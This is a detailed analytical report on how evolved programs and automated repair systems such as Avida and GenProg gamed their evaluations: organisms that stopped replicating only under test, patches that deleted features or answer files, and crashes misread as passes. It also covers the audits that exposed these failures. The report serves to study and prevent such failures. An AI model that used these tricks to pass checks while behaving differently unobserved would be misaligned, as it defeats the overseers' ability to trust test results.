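One of Ray's organisms exploited a loophole in how Tierra allotted processor time. It appeared at the end of a run of fifteen billion instructions, in which the length of each organism's turn equaled its size. Tierra measured size by the memory an organism claimed. This organism was 36 instructions long but claimed a block of 72, so it received twice as much time. Although the trick required 18 steps instead of 15 for every three instructions copied, the copying loop still ran about 1.7 times as fast as it would have otherwise. Ray calls the doubled claim simply another adaptation, which is reasonable in an experiment without a set goal, but a researcher who had meant the rule to be neutral between sizes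 would have had to change it.

### Organisms that stopped copying during a test

Avida, which Charles Ofria helped to develop in the 1990s, also runs its organisms on simulated processors but separates them more strictly. Each organism has its own memory in one cell of a grid and normally can't run a neighbour's code. An organism's offspring takes over a cell and replaces any organism already there. Organisms receive numbers as inputs, and Avida rewards those that perform certain tasks, such as simple logical operations on the numbers, by running them faster, which lets them reproduce sooner.

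Ofria was studying how organisms evolve under high mutation rates. In their collection of anecdotes, Lehman and colleagues report that he wanted to separate the benefit of performing tasks from robustness, the ability to withstand harmful mutations. To study robustness by itself, he tried to stop the organisms from getting faster at reproducing. After every mutation, the system paused and ran the mutant in a separate test environment to measure how fast it copied itself. The system then removed any mutant that was faster than its parent.

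Replication rates stayed constant for a while, as Ofria expected, but then began to rise. He discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they appeared not to replicate in the test. In the main population, where the inputs varied, they replicated faster than their ancestors.

The test itself selected for code that responded to the test, which required no awareness on the organisms' part. For example, a mutation might make an organism skip its copying routine whenever its first input is a certain number. If that number is one of the test's fixed inputs, the organism's replication rate in the test is zero, which is not faster than its parent's rate, so the organism stays in the population. There it rarely meets that number and replicates almost as fast as it would without the mutation.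 Its descendants can then acquire faster copying without failing the test, while organisms with the same improvements but no check on the first input fail and are removed.

The rule was weak partly because it had only an upper limit. If Ofria had looked separately at mutants that didn't replicate at all in the test, he might have noticed that some left many offspring outside it. He would still have missed organisms that only slowed to their parents' rate during the test.

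Ofria's first fix was to give the test environment the same random distribution of inputs as the main one. This helped, but replication rates continued to improve. The organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had an even chance of skipping it in the test and so surviving. Its program didn't need a random number generator, because the inputs were random. It could, for example, perform the task only when its first input was odd.

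A simple model shows why performing the task half the time works well. Suppose an organism performs the task with probability p on any given occasion, and the system removes it if it does so in the test. It passes with probability 1 − p. If the test and a later occasion in the main environment are independent, the chance that it passes the test and then performs the task is p(1 − p). For 1,000 mutants, the expected numbers are:

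| Chance of performing the task | Pass the test | Pass and later perform the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1,000 | 0 |
| 20% | 800 | 160 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 |
| 80% | 200 | 160 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The product is highest at p = 1/2, where a quarter of the mutants benefit. An organism that never performs the task always passes but gains nothing, and one that always performs it never passes.

More tests would reduce the problem without removing it. An organism that performs the task with probability p each time has a p(1 − p)ᵏ chance of passing k independent tests and then performing the task. This chance is highest at p = 1/(k + 1). With ten tests, the best strategy is to perform the task about 9% of the time, and the chance of success falls to about 3.5%, from 25% with one test. That may still be enough in a large population that reproduces for thousands of generations.

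The model leaves out most of what happens after the test. In Ofria's system only a mutation triggered a test, so exact copies of a surviving organism could keep performing the task without being tested again. This favours a higher p than the model alone would favour. Later mutations in the same line of descent triggered more tests, which favours a lower p. The model also ignores the size of the reward and the possibility that an organism performs several tasks, each with its own probability.

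Tracking replication rates along each lineage finally worked. The system eliminated, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. An organism could no longer gain by behaving differently in a separate test, because the decision to eliminate it was based on its replication in the population where it lived.

By the definitions used here, this is a loophole, since the organisms didn't alter the test or its records. A stronger enclosure around the test environment would not have helped, because the enclosure's fixed inputs were part of what made the test distinguishable from the main environment. The story comes first-hand from Ofria, a co-author of the collection, but it is limited as evidence because the account gives no replication rates and doesn't list an evolved organism's code.

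### Two cases from 1997

The five-in-a-row player mentioned earlier, which won by requesting moves extremely far away, is another of the cases that Lehman and colleagues collected. It came from a graduate course in artificial intelligence at the University of Texas at Austin, where most students entered programs that searched through possible moves. This player was a neural network produced by an evolutionary method that researchers had previously used for Othello. It gave its move as coordinates, and the output units that produced them used an exponential function, so their values could vary enormously. When the input to such a unit rises from 5 to 20, for example, its output rises from about 148 to about 485 million.

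The range mattered because of how the opponents stored the board. If a program keeps a full square grid and the next move is 100,000 squares away both horizontally and vertically, the grid needs 10 billion squares. At one byte per square, that takes 10 gigabytes, hundreds of times the memory of an ordinary personal computer in 1997. A program that keeps only a list of the occupied squares would need a few extra bytes.

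This case fits crashing best of the four outcomes, because the player scored when other programs failed. But limiting the player's memory or file access would not have prevented it, since the player only returned a move. The organisers could have rejected moves beyond a certain distance, or the opponents could have stored the board differently.

Feldt's aircraft controllers used the overflow loophole described earlier. A landing aircraft hooked a cable attached to two drums, and the evolved program adjusted the pressure on the drums to stop the aircraft smoothly. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulated physics. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot, so a force that overflowed to zero received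 a perfect score.

A 16-bit whole number illustrates the effect. It can hold values from 0 to 65,535, and adding 1 to the largest value brings it back to 0. A force of 65,536 units would therefore count as no force, and a force of 65,546 as only 10. A controller wouldn't have to hit one exact value, because any force slightly above a multiple of 65,536 would look gentle. (The anecdote's title refers to floating-point numbers. These normally overflow to infinity, while whole numbers wrap round to zero, so the exact fault is uncertain.)

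Karl Sims had run into similar problems in 1994 with simulated creatures that evolved to swim and jump. Some twitched small body parts so quickly that errors in the motion calculation built up and pushed them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Others knocked two corners of their own bodies together, which triggered a collision bug that threw them into the air. After he patched the simulator, the creatures evolved movements that obeyed its intended physics.

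Feldt's discovery contributed to the idea of using evolution deliberately to find faults in software. Feldt (1998) also proposed using genetic programming to produce many versions of the same program, so that a majority could outvote the few that failed on a given input. This works only if the versions fail on different inputs. Controllers evolved in the same faulty simulator may all exploit the same fault, in which case a vote among them gives no protection. Feldt produced 80 controllers and ran them on 10,000 test cases. Their failures differed, but diversity was limited among the best-performing programs.

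## Program repair on real software, 2009 to 2013

GenProg, the repair system that Weimer and colleagues introduced in 2009, evolves real C programs such as web servers and language interpreters. It runs them as ordinary processes on the test machine, whereas Tierra's organisms and Feldt's aircraft controllers could act only inside a simulator.

Most of what outsiders know about the resulting problems comes from the slides for *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Weimer's 2013 keynote at a symposium on search-based software engineering. In the published abstract, Weimer had promised to discuss mistakes only "time permitting", but the slides list about ten things that went wrong. The list is first-hand, but each case gets only a line or two, without dates, code or counts of how often it happened.

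### How GenProg makes and scores a patch

GenProg needs a faulty program, a test that exposes the fault, and a few tests that the program already passes. It runs the program on every test and records which statements each test executes. In the original version, a statement that only the failing test executes gets a weight of 1.0. If a passing test executes it too, its weight is usually 0.01. GenProg never changes statements that the failing test doesn't execute. The usual mutation rate is 0.06, so each time GenProg mutates the program, a statement with a weight of 1.0 has a 6% chance of changing and one with a weight of 0.01 has a 0.06% chance.

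The divisor program described earlier, which prints the right answer for 0 and 55 and then loops forever, shows how this works. Only the failing test reaches the statement that prints the answer early, so most mutations happen there. If GenProg inserts a copy of the program's final exit statement after the early print, the program stops when it should and passes every test.

GenProg copies existing statements instead of generating new ones because a program with a bug in one place often handles a similar situation correctly elsewhere. It keeps a small population, typically 40 variants, for at most ten generations. In *GenProg*, a 2012 paper, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues report that 77% of trials on 16 C programs produced a repair, in about six minutes on average.

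Later versions of GenProg store each candidate as a short list of edits, such as "delete statement 10", and apply the edits to the original program before compiling it. *Current challenges in automatic software repair* (Le Goues, Forrest and Weimer, 2013) summarises a trial on 105 bugs that developers had fixed in eight open-source programs. The projects' own test suites supplied 10,193 tests, of which 8,471 were for the PHP interpreter. GenProg repaired about half of the bugs, with each run limited to 12 hours on rented cloud machines. To save time, it first ran each candidate on the bug-exposing tests and a random sample of the others, then ran the full suite only on candidates that passed all of these.

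Earlier researchers had protected their machines by choosing a safe language for the candidates. GenProg could not do this because it was built to repair existing C software. A compiled C program runs with the permissions of the user who started it and can delete that user's files, start and stop processes, request memory and open network connections.

The rule against inventing code didn't help much here, because the existing code already contains dangerous statements. A web server has to open network connections, and the PHP interpreter includes functions that delete files, send email and start other programs. A mutation can cause harm by putting one of these calls in the wrong place or removing the condition that guards it. In the 2012 paper, Le Goues and colleagues again suggested a sandbox and a timeout.

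### Patches that removed the feature

GenProg tried to repair nullhttpd, a small web server, on what Weimer calls day one in his slides. Browsers use a GET request to fetch a page and a POST request to send data, such as a completed form. A POST request states the length of its data, and nullhttpd used that number without checking it. An attacker could give a negative length to make the server write past the end of the memory it had reserved, and so take control of the server.

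The harness had one test with such an attack and five tests with ordinary GET requests. GenProg's patch removed POST. No passing test reached the POST code, so every statement in it had a weight of 1.0, which made its removal likely. Deleting the code was also the easiest way to survive the attack.

With the usual weights of 10 and 1, the patch scored the maximum of 15. Adding a sixth test, an ordinary POST request, raises the maximum to 16. The patch that removes POST still scores 15 and the unrepaired server only 6, so selection would still favour the patch as a parent, but the search would no longer stop there. The extra test also lowers the weight of any POST code it reaches to 0.01. With this test, GenProg found a patch that sent POST data through another part of the server, which already checked the length.

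This is a loophole, because the harness worked correctly and the remedy was a test for the missing feature. Weimer and colleagues defended the first patch as a reasonable quick fix, safer than the common practice of switching a server to read-only mode during an attack. That may be true for an administrator who knows what the patch removed, but the score of 15 does not show that anything was removed.

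Other patches in the GenProg papers removed functionality that no test checked. The patch for indent, a program that tidies source code, removed the handling of one style of comment. The fault in PHP was in the code that replaces a single character throughout a text, and the patch disabled such replacements. Le Goues and colleagues tested the patched PHP with 12,375 real requests to a university's room-booking system and found little effect. The booking system called the faulty function in 28 places, but 11 of those calls replaced longer strings, which still worked, and many of the others rarely ran. Later audits counted how often such patches passed as repairs.

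In an evaluation by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, GenProg produced a sorting program that returned an empty list. The tests checked only that the output was in order. A typical check of this kind compares each pair of neighbouring items and fails if the first is larger than the second. An empty list has no pairs to compare, so it passes.

The remedy on Weimer's slide is more tests, but adding inputs without changing the check would not help, because the empty list would still pass. So would a program that always prints 1, 2, 3. The fault is in the oracle, which also has to check that the output contains the same items as the input.

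Tests for security bugs can have a similar weakness. The test attack on lighttpd, another web server, was meant to retrieve the machine's list of user accounts, and the candidate passed if the list did not come back. A crashed server would pass this test, though it would fail others in the suite. The nullhttpd attack test avoided this problem because the harness requested an ordinary page after the attack and required the correct reply.

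### The deleted answer file

Another version of GenProg worked on assembly code and compiled programs instead of C source. In one case, each test compared your-output.txt with trusted-output.txt. According to Weimer's slide, GenProg's fix was to delete the trusted file and output nothing.

Weimer and colleagues had warned in 2009 that evolved programs might delete files. The slide doesn't give the cause of this deletion, but mutations to assembly code can easily produce one. In C, the statement that deletes a file includes the file's name, whereas in assembly code one instruction loads the address of the name and a later one makes the call. If a mutation removes the loading instruction, the call deletes whichever file is named at the leftover address.

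The candidate did the damage while running, and the damage took effect when the harness compared the outputs. The harness should keep the answers where candidates can't write, and treat a missing answer file as a harness error.

In Lehman and colleagues' more dramatic version, many perfect scores suddenly appeared after several generations, although the programs were clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted all the target files, and the test function then gave perfect scores to it and "all of its peers". The slide describes only one successful repair and includes nothing about the rest of the population.

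The difference may depend on how the harness treated the missing file, which neither account explains. One possibility is that the harness read a missing file as an empty one, so only a candidate that printed nothing would match it. This fits the slide, where printing nothing is half of the trick. If so, a correct program would fail once the file was missing, and selection would favour programs that printed nothing.

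The other possibility is that the harness ran a comparison tool and counted any test without a reported difference as a pass. If one of the files is missing, the Unix tool diff prints an error message to standard error and lists no differences. A harness that checked only the list would pass every later candidate, whatever it printed. This fits the 2018 version, but the first candidate would not have needed empty output to pass.

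Lehman and colleagues cite a four-page paper on the assembly-code system for their version of the story. In that paper, *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code*, Schulte, Forrest and Weimer (2010) report no deleted answer file and no sudden increase in perfect scores. They do warn that a candidate could execute arbitrary code on the test machine. Their fitness function adds up the weights of the tests passed, whereas the score in the story depended on how much the output differed from the target.

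The citation probably refers to the project rather than to a published report of the incident. Schulte, Forrest and Weimer all co-wrote the 2018 collection, so its account may also be first-hand. The deletion is well supported, since Weimer described it five years earlier. The collection is the only source for the claim that the whole population got perfect scores.

### A crash that counted as a pass

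Another false pass came from the way Unix reports how a program ended. When a program finishes, the system gives its parent process a number called the wait status, which combines the exit code the program returned (zero for success) with the number of the signal that killed it, if one did. The parent has to shift or mask the bits of the wait status to extract either value.

In some runs on PHP, the project's own test harness and GenProg's wrapper around it handled this shifting differently. GenProg's fix made the program always crash with a segmentation fault (an error caused by accessing memory the program isn't allowed to use), and the crash counted as a passed test.

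The slide gives no numbers, so this explanation is reconstructed from the usual Unix rules. The upper eight bits of a 16-bit wait status hold the exit code, so an exit code of 1 appears as 256. The lowest seven bits hold the signal number, which is 11 for a segmentation fault. If the system also saves a copy of the crashed program's memory, it adds 128. To recover the exit code, the parent shifts the status right by eight bits, which is the same as dividing by 256 and dropping the remainder.

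| How the program ended | Wait status | After the shift | Reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exit code 0 | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| Exit code 1 | 256 | 1 | Fail |
| Segmentation fault | 11 | 0 | Pass |
| Segmentation fault, memory saved | 139 | 0 | Pass |
| Killed by signal 9 | 9 | 0 | Pass |

The correct procedure is to check the lowest seven bits first. If they aren't zero, a signal killed the program and the exit code is meaningless. The faulty procedure could pass even a program stuck in an infinite loop, because harnesses often use signal 9 to stop programs that run too long.

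An extra layer between the harness and the candidate, such as a Unix shell, can hide the mistake. When a command dies of signal 11, the shell that ran it normally exits with code 128 + 11, or 139. The shell's parent then receives a wait status of 139 × 256, or 35,584, which the shift turns back into 139, indicating failure. The same line of code may therefore detect the crash only when a shell sits in between. That would help explain how two harnesses, each correct on its own, could disagree when someone combined them.

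A candidate that crashes immediately on every test would then get a perfect score, and random mutation produces such candidates easily. Like Feldt's overflow, this is a loophole that relies on a bug in the harness, rather than tampering, because the candidate doesn't alter the harness. The fix belongs in the code that reads the exit status, since neither a sandbox nor more tests with the same wrapper would have caught the error. Weimer asked his audience who would be responsible for such a fault at a company.

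Some of the projects' tests gave false results for reasons unrelated to the candidate program. One passed only if the date was earlier than December 31, 2012. Another compared files' modification times with fixed values, so it could fail if the harness had copied the files. A third generated a random identifier beginning with 999 but, because of a developer's typo, checked that it began with 9996. If the fourth character is a random digit, any program passes this test one time in ten. If this were the test that exposes the bug, about four in a population of 40 unrepaired programs would pass it by chance, and GenProg could return one of them as a repair.

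### Candidates that stopped the search

The next group of cases affected how candidates ran. They include the sleeping programs mentioned earlier, which escaped a check on processor time. A program waiting for network data that never arrives can escape the same way. The remedy is to limit elapsed time as well.

Mutation may have produced both looping and sleeping programs, with the check removing only the looping ones. This explanation is simpler than selection favouring sleep, because a candidate that never finishes gets no score and can't become a parent unless the harness gives credit for unfinished tests. Weimer's and Lehman and colleagues' wording suggests selection, however. Weimer writes that the programs slept "to avoid" the check, and Lehman and colleagues write that GenProg produced them "in response" to it.

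Programs that sleep forever can stop a search even if selection doesn't favor them. If one candidate in 200 sleeps forever and the harness tests eight at a time, sleeping programs will fill all eight places after about 1,600 candidates, or 40 generations with a population of 40.

Other candidates requested memory in an endless loop until Linux ran short of it. Linux then kills a process to free memory, and sometimes it killed GenProg itself. Linux tends to choose processes that use a lot of memory, although Weimer's slide calls the choice random. Early versions of GenProg used a lot because they kept a complete syntax tree of the program for every candidate, which may have made GenProg likely to be killed. For at least 36 of the 105 bugs, a population of 40 to 80 such trees did not fit in 1.7 gigabytes. A memory limit on each candidate would make its requests fail before the rest of the machine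 ran short.

This is crashing, one of the four outcomes. The search loses whatever GenProg had not yet saved, with no benefit to the candidate.

Some candidates killed the parent shell, the process that had started them. Weimer doesn't describe how, but a small mutation could do it. Server programs often start child processes and later stop them by sending a signal to each child's process number. In Unix, a signal sent to process number 0 goes to every process in the sender's group, which may include the shell running the tests. If a mutation deletes the statement that stores the child's number and the variable still contains zero, a routine clean-up kills the shell. The harness then has no exit status to read. Running each candidate in its own process group would prevent this accident, and running it under a separate user account would stop it from signalling the harness at all.

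Compilation also caused trouble, because the GenProg team had handled infinite loops in tests but had not expected them during the build. GenProg built each candidate with the project's own build command, and some projects, such as language interpreters, run the newly built program to finish the build. Python's build, for example, used the new interpreter to prepare parts of the standard library. A candidate interpreter with an infinite loop could therefore hang during the build, before any test timeout applied. The build needs its own timeout and should run in the same sandbox as the tests.

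Schulte and colleagues had met a different version of this problem by 2010. The standard tools gcc and as, which turn assembly code into executable programs, often stalled indefinitely when given mutated code. This happened while the candidate was still a text file, before it could run. The team set an eight-second timeout on this step and on all the tests, and evaluated the candidates in a virtual machine.

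Some candidates also ignored the standard signals for ending a program. Unix allows this because a program can catch the usual termination signal and run its own code instead, for example to save its data before exiting. A timeout stops such a program only if the harness follows up with signal 9, which no program can catch.

These problems affected the published results. Schulte and colleagues compared their assembly-code system with the original GenProg on GenProg's test programs, but they left out atris, a Tetris game, and flex, a tool that generates parts of compilers, because the tests for these two had not isolated runaway candidates well enough. On the seven programs in the main comparison, the assembly version averaged 74.4 fitness evaluations per repair, against 63.6 for the C version. Leaving out two programs whose candidates were especially hard to control may have made assembly-level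 repair look easier than it was.

### Email from the test machines

In the last case, candidates emailed developers so often that Amazon, whose cloud GenProg was running on, warned the team that it looked like a spammer. The slide doesn't include the program's name. It may have been one that reports its own errors by email, since a mutated version could fail repeatedly and send a message each time.

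The emails didn't change any score, so they were not interference as this report defines it. They could easily have become interference if Amazon had suspended the account, because that would have stopped every evaluation on those machines. Amazon's cloud machines at the time were virtual machines, so the candidates were already running inside the general kind of enclosure that the GenProg papers recommend. The enclosure protected Amazon's hardware and other customers' data but left the network connection open. To prevent the emails, the team would have had to block the candidates' outgoing traffic while still allowing the local connections that a web server needs for its tests.

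## Audits of accepted patches, 2015

Two studies published in the summer of 2015 followed Weimer's anecdotes with the first systematic counts of wrong patches that repair systems had accepted. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined published repairs of real C programs. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) evaluated repair tools on students' homework, using tests that the tools had not used to judge the fixes.

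### Patches that failed their own tests

Qi and colleagues at MIT examined three systems. GenProg's developers had reported repairing 55 of the 105 bugs in their benchmark. RSRepair replaces GenProg's evolutionary search with random search, and its developers had reported repairing all 24 bugs they tried. AE tries single edits one at a time, and its developers had reported repairing 54 bugs in GenProg's benchmark. Both later systems reused GenProg's tests, so a fault in those tests could affect all three.

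GenProg, RSRepair and AE are each supposed to accept a patch only if the patched program gives the right output on every test. Qi and colleagues call such a patch plausible. They applied the published patches, recompiled the programs, ran them on the same test inputs and compared the outputs with the correct ones. Only 110 of GenProg's 414 patches were plausible, as were 44 of the 120 they examined from RSRepair (the first five for each bug) and 27 of AE's 54. They found no plausible patch for 37 of the 55 bugs GenProg had patched, 14 of RSRepair's 24 and 27 of AE's 54.

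Incorrect patches passed mainly because some tests did not check the program's output. For libtiff, a set of tools for TIFF images, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the tool exited with code 0. A tool that stopped at once without writing an image could pass such a test. Of the 155 patches GenProg accepted for libtiff, 137 produced wrong outputs.

The PHP tests had a more unusual fault, because PHP's developers had written the test script in PHP and GenProg's harness ran it on the patched interpreter being tested. The harness checked only the script's exit status. According to Qi and colleagues, it could accept a patch if the script passed every test, if the script crashed with a segmentation fault, or if the faulty interpreter made the script exit with 0 although a test had failed. In the slides for their conference talk, they reduce one accepted patch to a main function that exits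 immediately with code 0, so the interpreter never runs the test script.

The quoted harness code confirms the earlier reconstruction of the crash that counted as a pass. The crash also stopped the test script, which was part of the harness, so it was interference as well as a loophole.

GenProg produced 196 patches for PHP, of which 29 were plausible and 167 were not. Those 167 and libtiff's 137 account for all 304 of GenProg's implausible patches. (Elsewhere the paper gives the two counts as 167 and 138, which don't add up to the overall total.) Its 63 patches for other programs all gave the right outputs on their tests. AE's 27 implausible patches also all came from PHP and libtiff. GenProg had no false acceptances on programs with better checks, so the false acceptances depended on how PHP and libtiff were tested.

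Qi (2015), in a master's thesis with the same title as the paper, explains that the software projects wrote the test cases and scripts for testing code written by people, while the GenProg team wrote the harness that called them. Checking the exit code may be good enough for code written by people, because they rarely submit an image tool that does nothing and reports success, but it is not good enough for a search that deletes statements at random.

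### Correct repairs and deleted code

A plausible patch can still be wrong on inputs that no test covers. Qi and colleagues checked the plausible patches by hand and found that five of GenProg's 414 patches were correct, and that these fixed two bugs. For each patch they judged plausible but wrong, they wrote a new test that the patch failed and the developers' own version passed. The last column of the table is for Kali, a system they built for comparison.

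| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE | Kali |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bugs attempted | 105 | 24 | 105 | 105 |
| Bugs reported as repaired | 55 | 24 | 54 | – |
| Bugs with a plausible patch | 18 | 10 | 27 | 27 |
| Bugs with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Both of GenProg's correct repairs remove an if statement. One removes Python's support for two-digit years, a change Python's developers had made on purpose. The original code therefore did not strictly have a bug, and the same is true of 36 of the benchmark's 105 entries.

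Most of the wrong patches also removed code. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to deleting one statement or block, or to inserting a single return or exit. Usually the test that exposed the fault was the only one that used the affected feature, as with the nullhttpd patch that removed support for POST requests. Some of the losses were serious. A patched gzip could no longer decompress non-zero files, and one libtiff patch removed a faulty overflow check, which restored a known vulnerability that let a remote attacker run code. Others mattered little because the original faults were small. Three of the bugs in the network analyser Wireshark were debugging messages that a developer had left switched on.

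Qi's thesis also covers the 11 repairs from GenProg's first two papers and finds nine wrong. The two correct repairs fix example programs of under 30 lines. The patch for uniq, which removes repeated lines from a file, made the program treat every file as empty. It still passed the tests because they checked only the exit code. Qi also disputes the 2009 description of the patch for indent. In Qi's trials, the patched program handled comments correctly but often stopped at an opening brace and cut off the rest of the file.

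The researchers then corrected the scripts, added their new tests and repeated every run that had produced a wrong patch, with the same random seeds. GenProg found 13 new patches, all wrong, for two bugs. After the researchers added two more tests, it found no patches.

One explanation is that GenProg couldn't generate most correct patches, since it can only delete, copy and move existing statements. SPR, a later system from the same MIT group, could generate correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could have generated only three of those patches. Another explanation is that the score gave the search little guidance. For most of the bugs, the original program fails only one test, so partial progress toward a repair doesn't raise the score.

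Kali was a test of how much the evolutionary search contributed. It has no population and makes no random choices. It ranks the program's statements, giving priority to those that only the failing tests run, and keeps the top 500. It then tries forcing each if condition to be true or false, inserting a return before each statement, and deleting each statement. This produces fewer than 1,700 patches per bug, while the earlier systems apparently had tens of thousands. Kali usually found its patches within tens of minutes, and it did at least as well as the other three systems on both plausible and correct patches.

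GenProg's original searches on PHP and libtiff often stopped at a false pass before they could find a better patch, but the repeated runs suggest that this had little effect on the comparison. With the corrected scripts, GenProg found no patches for any of the 37 bugs on which it had previously produced only implausible ones. Kali found plausible patches for two of those bugs.

The paper that introduced Kali doesn't recommend it for producing repairs, but suggests that its deletions can show a developer where a fault is. Kali is mainly useful here as a baseline. If deleting code in a fixed order does as well as an evolutionary search, then passing the tests is weak evidence that the search has repaired anything.

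Even the corrected libtiff scripts were unreliable. Parts of a TIFF file can change from run to run without affecting the image, so the researchers compared only selected elements of the files. According to Qi's thesis, 12 of Kali's libtiff patches passed these checks, but seven were rejected after a manual inspection of the images.

The MIT group was developing competing repair systems, so it had an interest in the outcome. But it published its new tests, which anyone can run, and Weimer commented on a draft of the paper. The benchmark is a more important limit, because PHP and libtiff supplied 351 of GenProg's 414 patches. The 73% share of implausible patches therefore can't serve as an estimate for program repair in general.

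### Separate tests for building and judging

Smith and colleagues, including GenProg's co-developer Claire Le Goues, wanted to measure how well patches work beyond the tests used to build them. This requires two good test suites for every program, which large projects rarely have, so they used six assignments from an introductory C course at the University of California, Davis, such as finding the median of three numbers. The instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long. The researchers collected 998 different faulty versions from the students' successive submissions.

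The instructor wrote one test suite from the assignment's requirements, without reference to any particular program. The researchers built the second with KLEE, a tool that analyses a program and generates inputs to reach its different branches. They ran KLEE on the instructor's solution and added tests by hand for any branches it missed. They then gave the first suite to a repair tool and used the second to judge its patches.

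The researchers tested GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (the original name of RSRepair) on the 778 versions that passed some of the instructor's tests and failed others. They ran each tool on each version 20 times with the full suite and 20 times with each of three smaller samples of it, for a total of 62,240 runs per tool. GenProg found at least one patch for 59.9% of the versions and TrpAutoRepair for 57.1%.

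All of these patches passed every test used to build them. The median patch from either tool passed 75.0% of the second suite, and the means were 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for TrpAutoRepair. Patches built with fewer tests did worse. When a program already passed most of the instructor's tests, TrpAutoRepair was more likely to break something in the second suite than to fix it.

The source of the tests mattered even more. When the researchers swapped the two suites, patches built with the generated tests did much worse on the instructor's. For example, one student's program for finding the median of three numbers failed when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. One of GenProg's patches made it return the third number in most cases where the second is smaller than the first. Among the six generated tests, only the input 2, 0, 1 has a second number smaller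 than the first, and its median is the third number. Given 6, 2, 8, the patched program returns 8 instead of 6. It passes five of the instructor's seven tests, one fewer than the student's original.

Smith and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, trimming a patch to its essential edits, made no measurable difference. The second was to combine at least three patches for the same bug and use their most common output, much like the majority vote Feldt proposed in 1998. Combined GenProg patches were not significantly better than single ones, because the individual patches were too similar to each other.

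The students provided a comparison with people. Each time they submitted a program, they learned how many of the instructor's tests it passed, but not what the tests were. They could also read the requirements, which the tools could not. Their final programs also often failed tests in the second suite, and the difference between students and tools was not statistically significant. (The paper's text and a figure caption differ on whether GenProg's mean was below or above the students'.) Fitting the available tests too closely is therefore not unique to random mutation, though first-year students are a weak benchmark for human programmers.

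The exact percentages need some caution because an earlier technical report on the same study (Smith and colleagues, 2015) gave GenProg's mean on the second suite as 83.5%, almost 15 points higher than in the published paper, from a nearly identical set of 956 versions. Smith and colleagues also wrote in the report that GenProg did slightly better than the students on average, but they left that claim out of the paper. In both the report and the paper, they found that patches often fail tests that were not used to build them, and that better test suites lead to better patches.

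### What neither study counted

The two studies measure different failures. Qi and colleagues reran accepted patches with a proper comparison of outputs, so they could separate errors in the harness from gaps in the tests, which are called loopholes in this report. Smith and colleagues used programs with simple outputs, and their figures mostly reflect loopholes.

Neither study recorded whether a candidate deleted an answer file, altered a score or killed a process. The closest count is the 167 false acceptances on PHP. If the three routes Qi and colleagues list are the only ones, in all 167 cases the faulty interpreter crashed the test script or made it wrongly report success. That would be an unusual kind of interference, because the harness itself used the candidate to run the script. Qi and colleagues didn't separate the crashes from the false reports.

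The 167 cases also don't show how often candidates interfere with their evaluation, which remained unmeasured. The audit covered only patches that the system accepted, not the many candidates it tried and rejected. A candidate that filled the disk or stopped the whole search would never appear among accepted patches. Smith and colleagues report that 85 of 8,884 failed tests on the students' faulty programs ended in a timeout, but those tests ran before any repair tool had changed the code.

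### The GenProg authors' defence

A decade later, GenProg's four original authors looked back on the system in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). They argue that tests are partial by nature, so one can always write an incorrect program that passes them. They relied on tests because most software has them and very little has a formal specification. They see GenProg's main contribution as showing that real programs could be repaired automatically at all.

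They also argue that later researchers' standard for judging patches, comparison with the developer's own fix, is "likely overly restrictive" because there are many ways to fix a bug. Their example is a GenProg patch for openldap, a directory server that attackers could crash. The patch removed a faulty loop that checked very large request tags, which also stopped the server from accepting any tag above 127. The official fix has no such limit, but openldap defines only 30 tags, so the two versions behave identically in practice.

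Le Goues and colleagues also argue that deleting a function may do users little harm. When they tested the PHP patch that disabled single-character replacements, the share of real requests whose results changed by even one byte was not statistically different from zero. They suggest that losing a rarely used function may be acceptable if a vulnerability is severe and no operator is available.

The point about partial tests is correct and explains the patches that were plausible but wrong, but not the 304 that gave wrong outputs on the tests used to accept them. Those were accepted because of errors in checking, which the GenProg team could have found by comparing outputs. The retrospective doesn't discuss them.

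The objection to a strict standard is partly valid against studies that judge a patch only by whether it matches the developer's. It is weaker against Qi and colleagues, who produced an input that makes each plausible but wrong patch fail. A critic could still argue that no user would ever send that input, as with openldap's unused tags, but would have to show this for each patch. Qi and colleagues did not audit openldap, and the same argument would not excuse a patch that leaves gzip unable to decompress ordinary files.

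The PHP case study shows only that one deletion did almost no harm to one site, whose past traffic was available for a replay. The libtiff patch that reopened a security hole would probably look just as harmless in such a replay, because ordinary traffic contains no attacks.

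## Sandboxes, test checks and the written record, 2010 to 2022

The 2015 audits counted wrong patches that repair systems had already accepted. To avoid accepting such patches, a developer can run each candidate in a sandbox and check that each test can fail a useless program. The manuals and papers for the main research tools show which of these precautions came with the software and which users had to add.

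### Tools for changing existing software

Genetic improvement uses genetic programming and similar search methods to repair existing software or make it run better. In *Gin*, Brownlee, Petke and colleagues (2019) argued that having to write a new system for each study was holding the field back. The field's community website, Genetic Improvement of Software, points to three shared tools. Gin changes Java programs, and PyGGI handles several languages. Magpie, which Aymeric Blot presented at the field's 2024 workshop, offers a choice of search algorithms and can tune a program's parameters.

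Genetic improvement is applied to real programs. Petke and Brownlee (2019) note in *Software Improvement with Gin* that developers had already adopted some evolved changes, citing Langdon's work on DNA analysis software as one example. The programme for *The 12th International Workshop on Genetic Improvement @ICSE 2023* (Genetic Improvement of Software, 2023) lists a talk by Langdon and Alexander on applying Magpie to OLC and H3, two libraries that convert map coordinates into short codes. A candidate version of an existing program can usually do whatever the original could, as GenProg's candidates showed.

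GenProg, PyGGI and Gin score candidate programs in different ways. GenProg calls a test script and treats exit code 0 as a pass. PyGGI runs a user-supplied command and reads the score from the printed output. Gin runs the project's tests with JUnit, the usual Java testing library, and can do so inside its own Java virtual machine. A candidate may be able to interfere with each of these methods.

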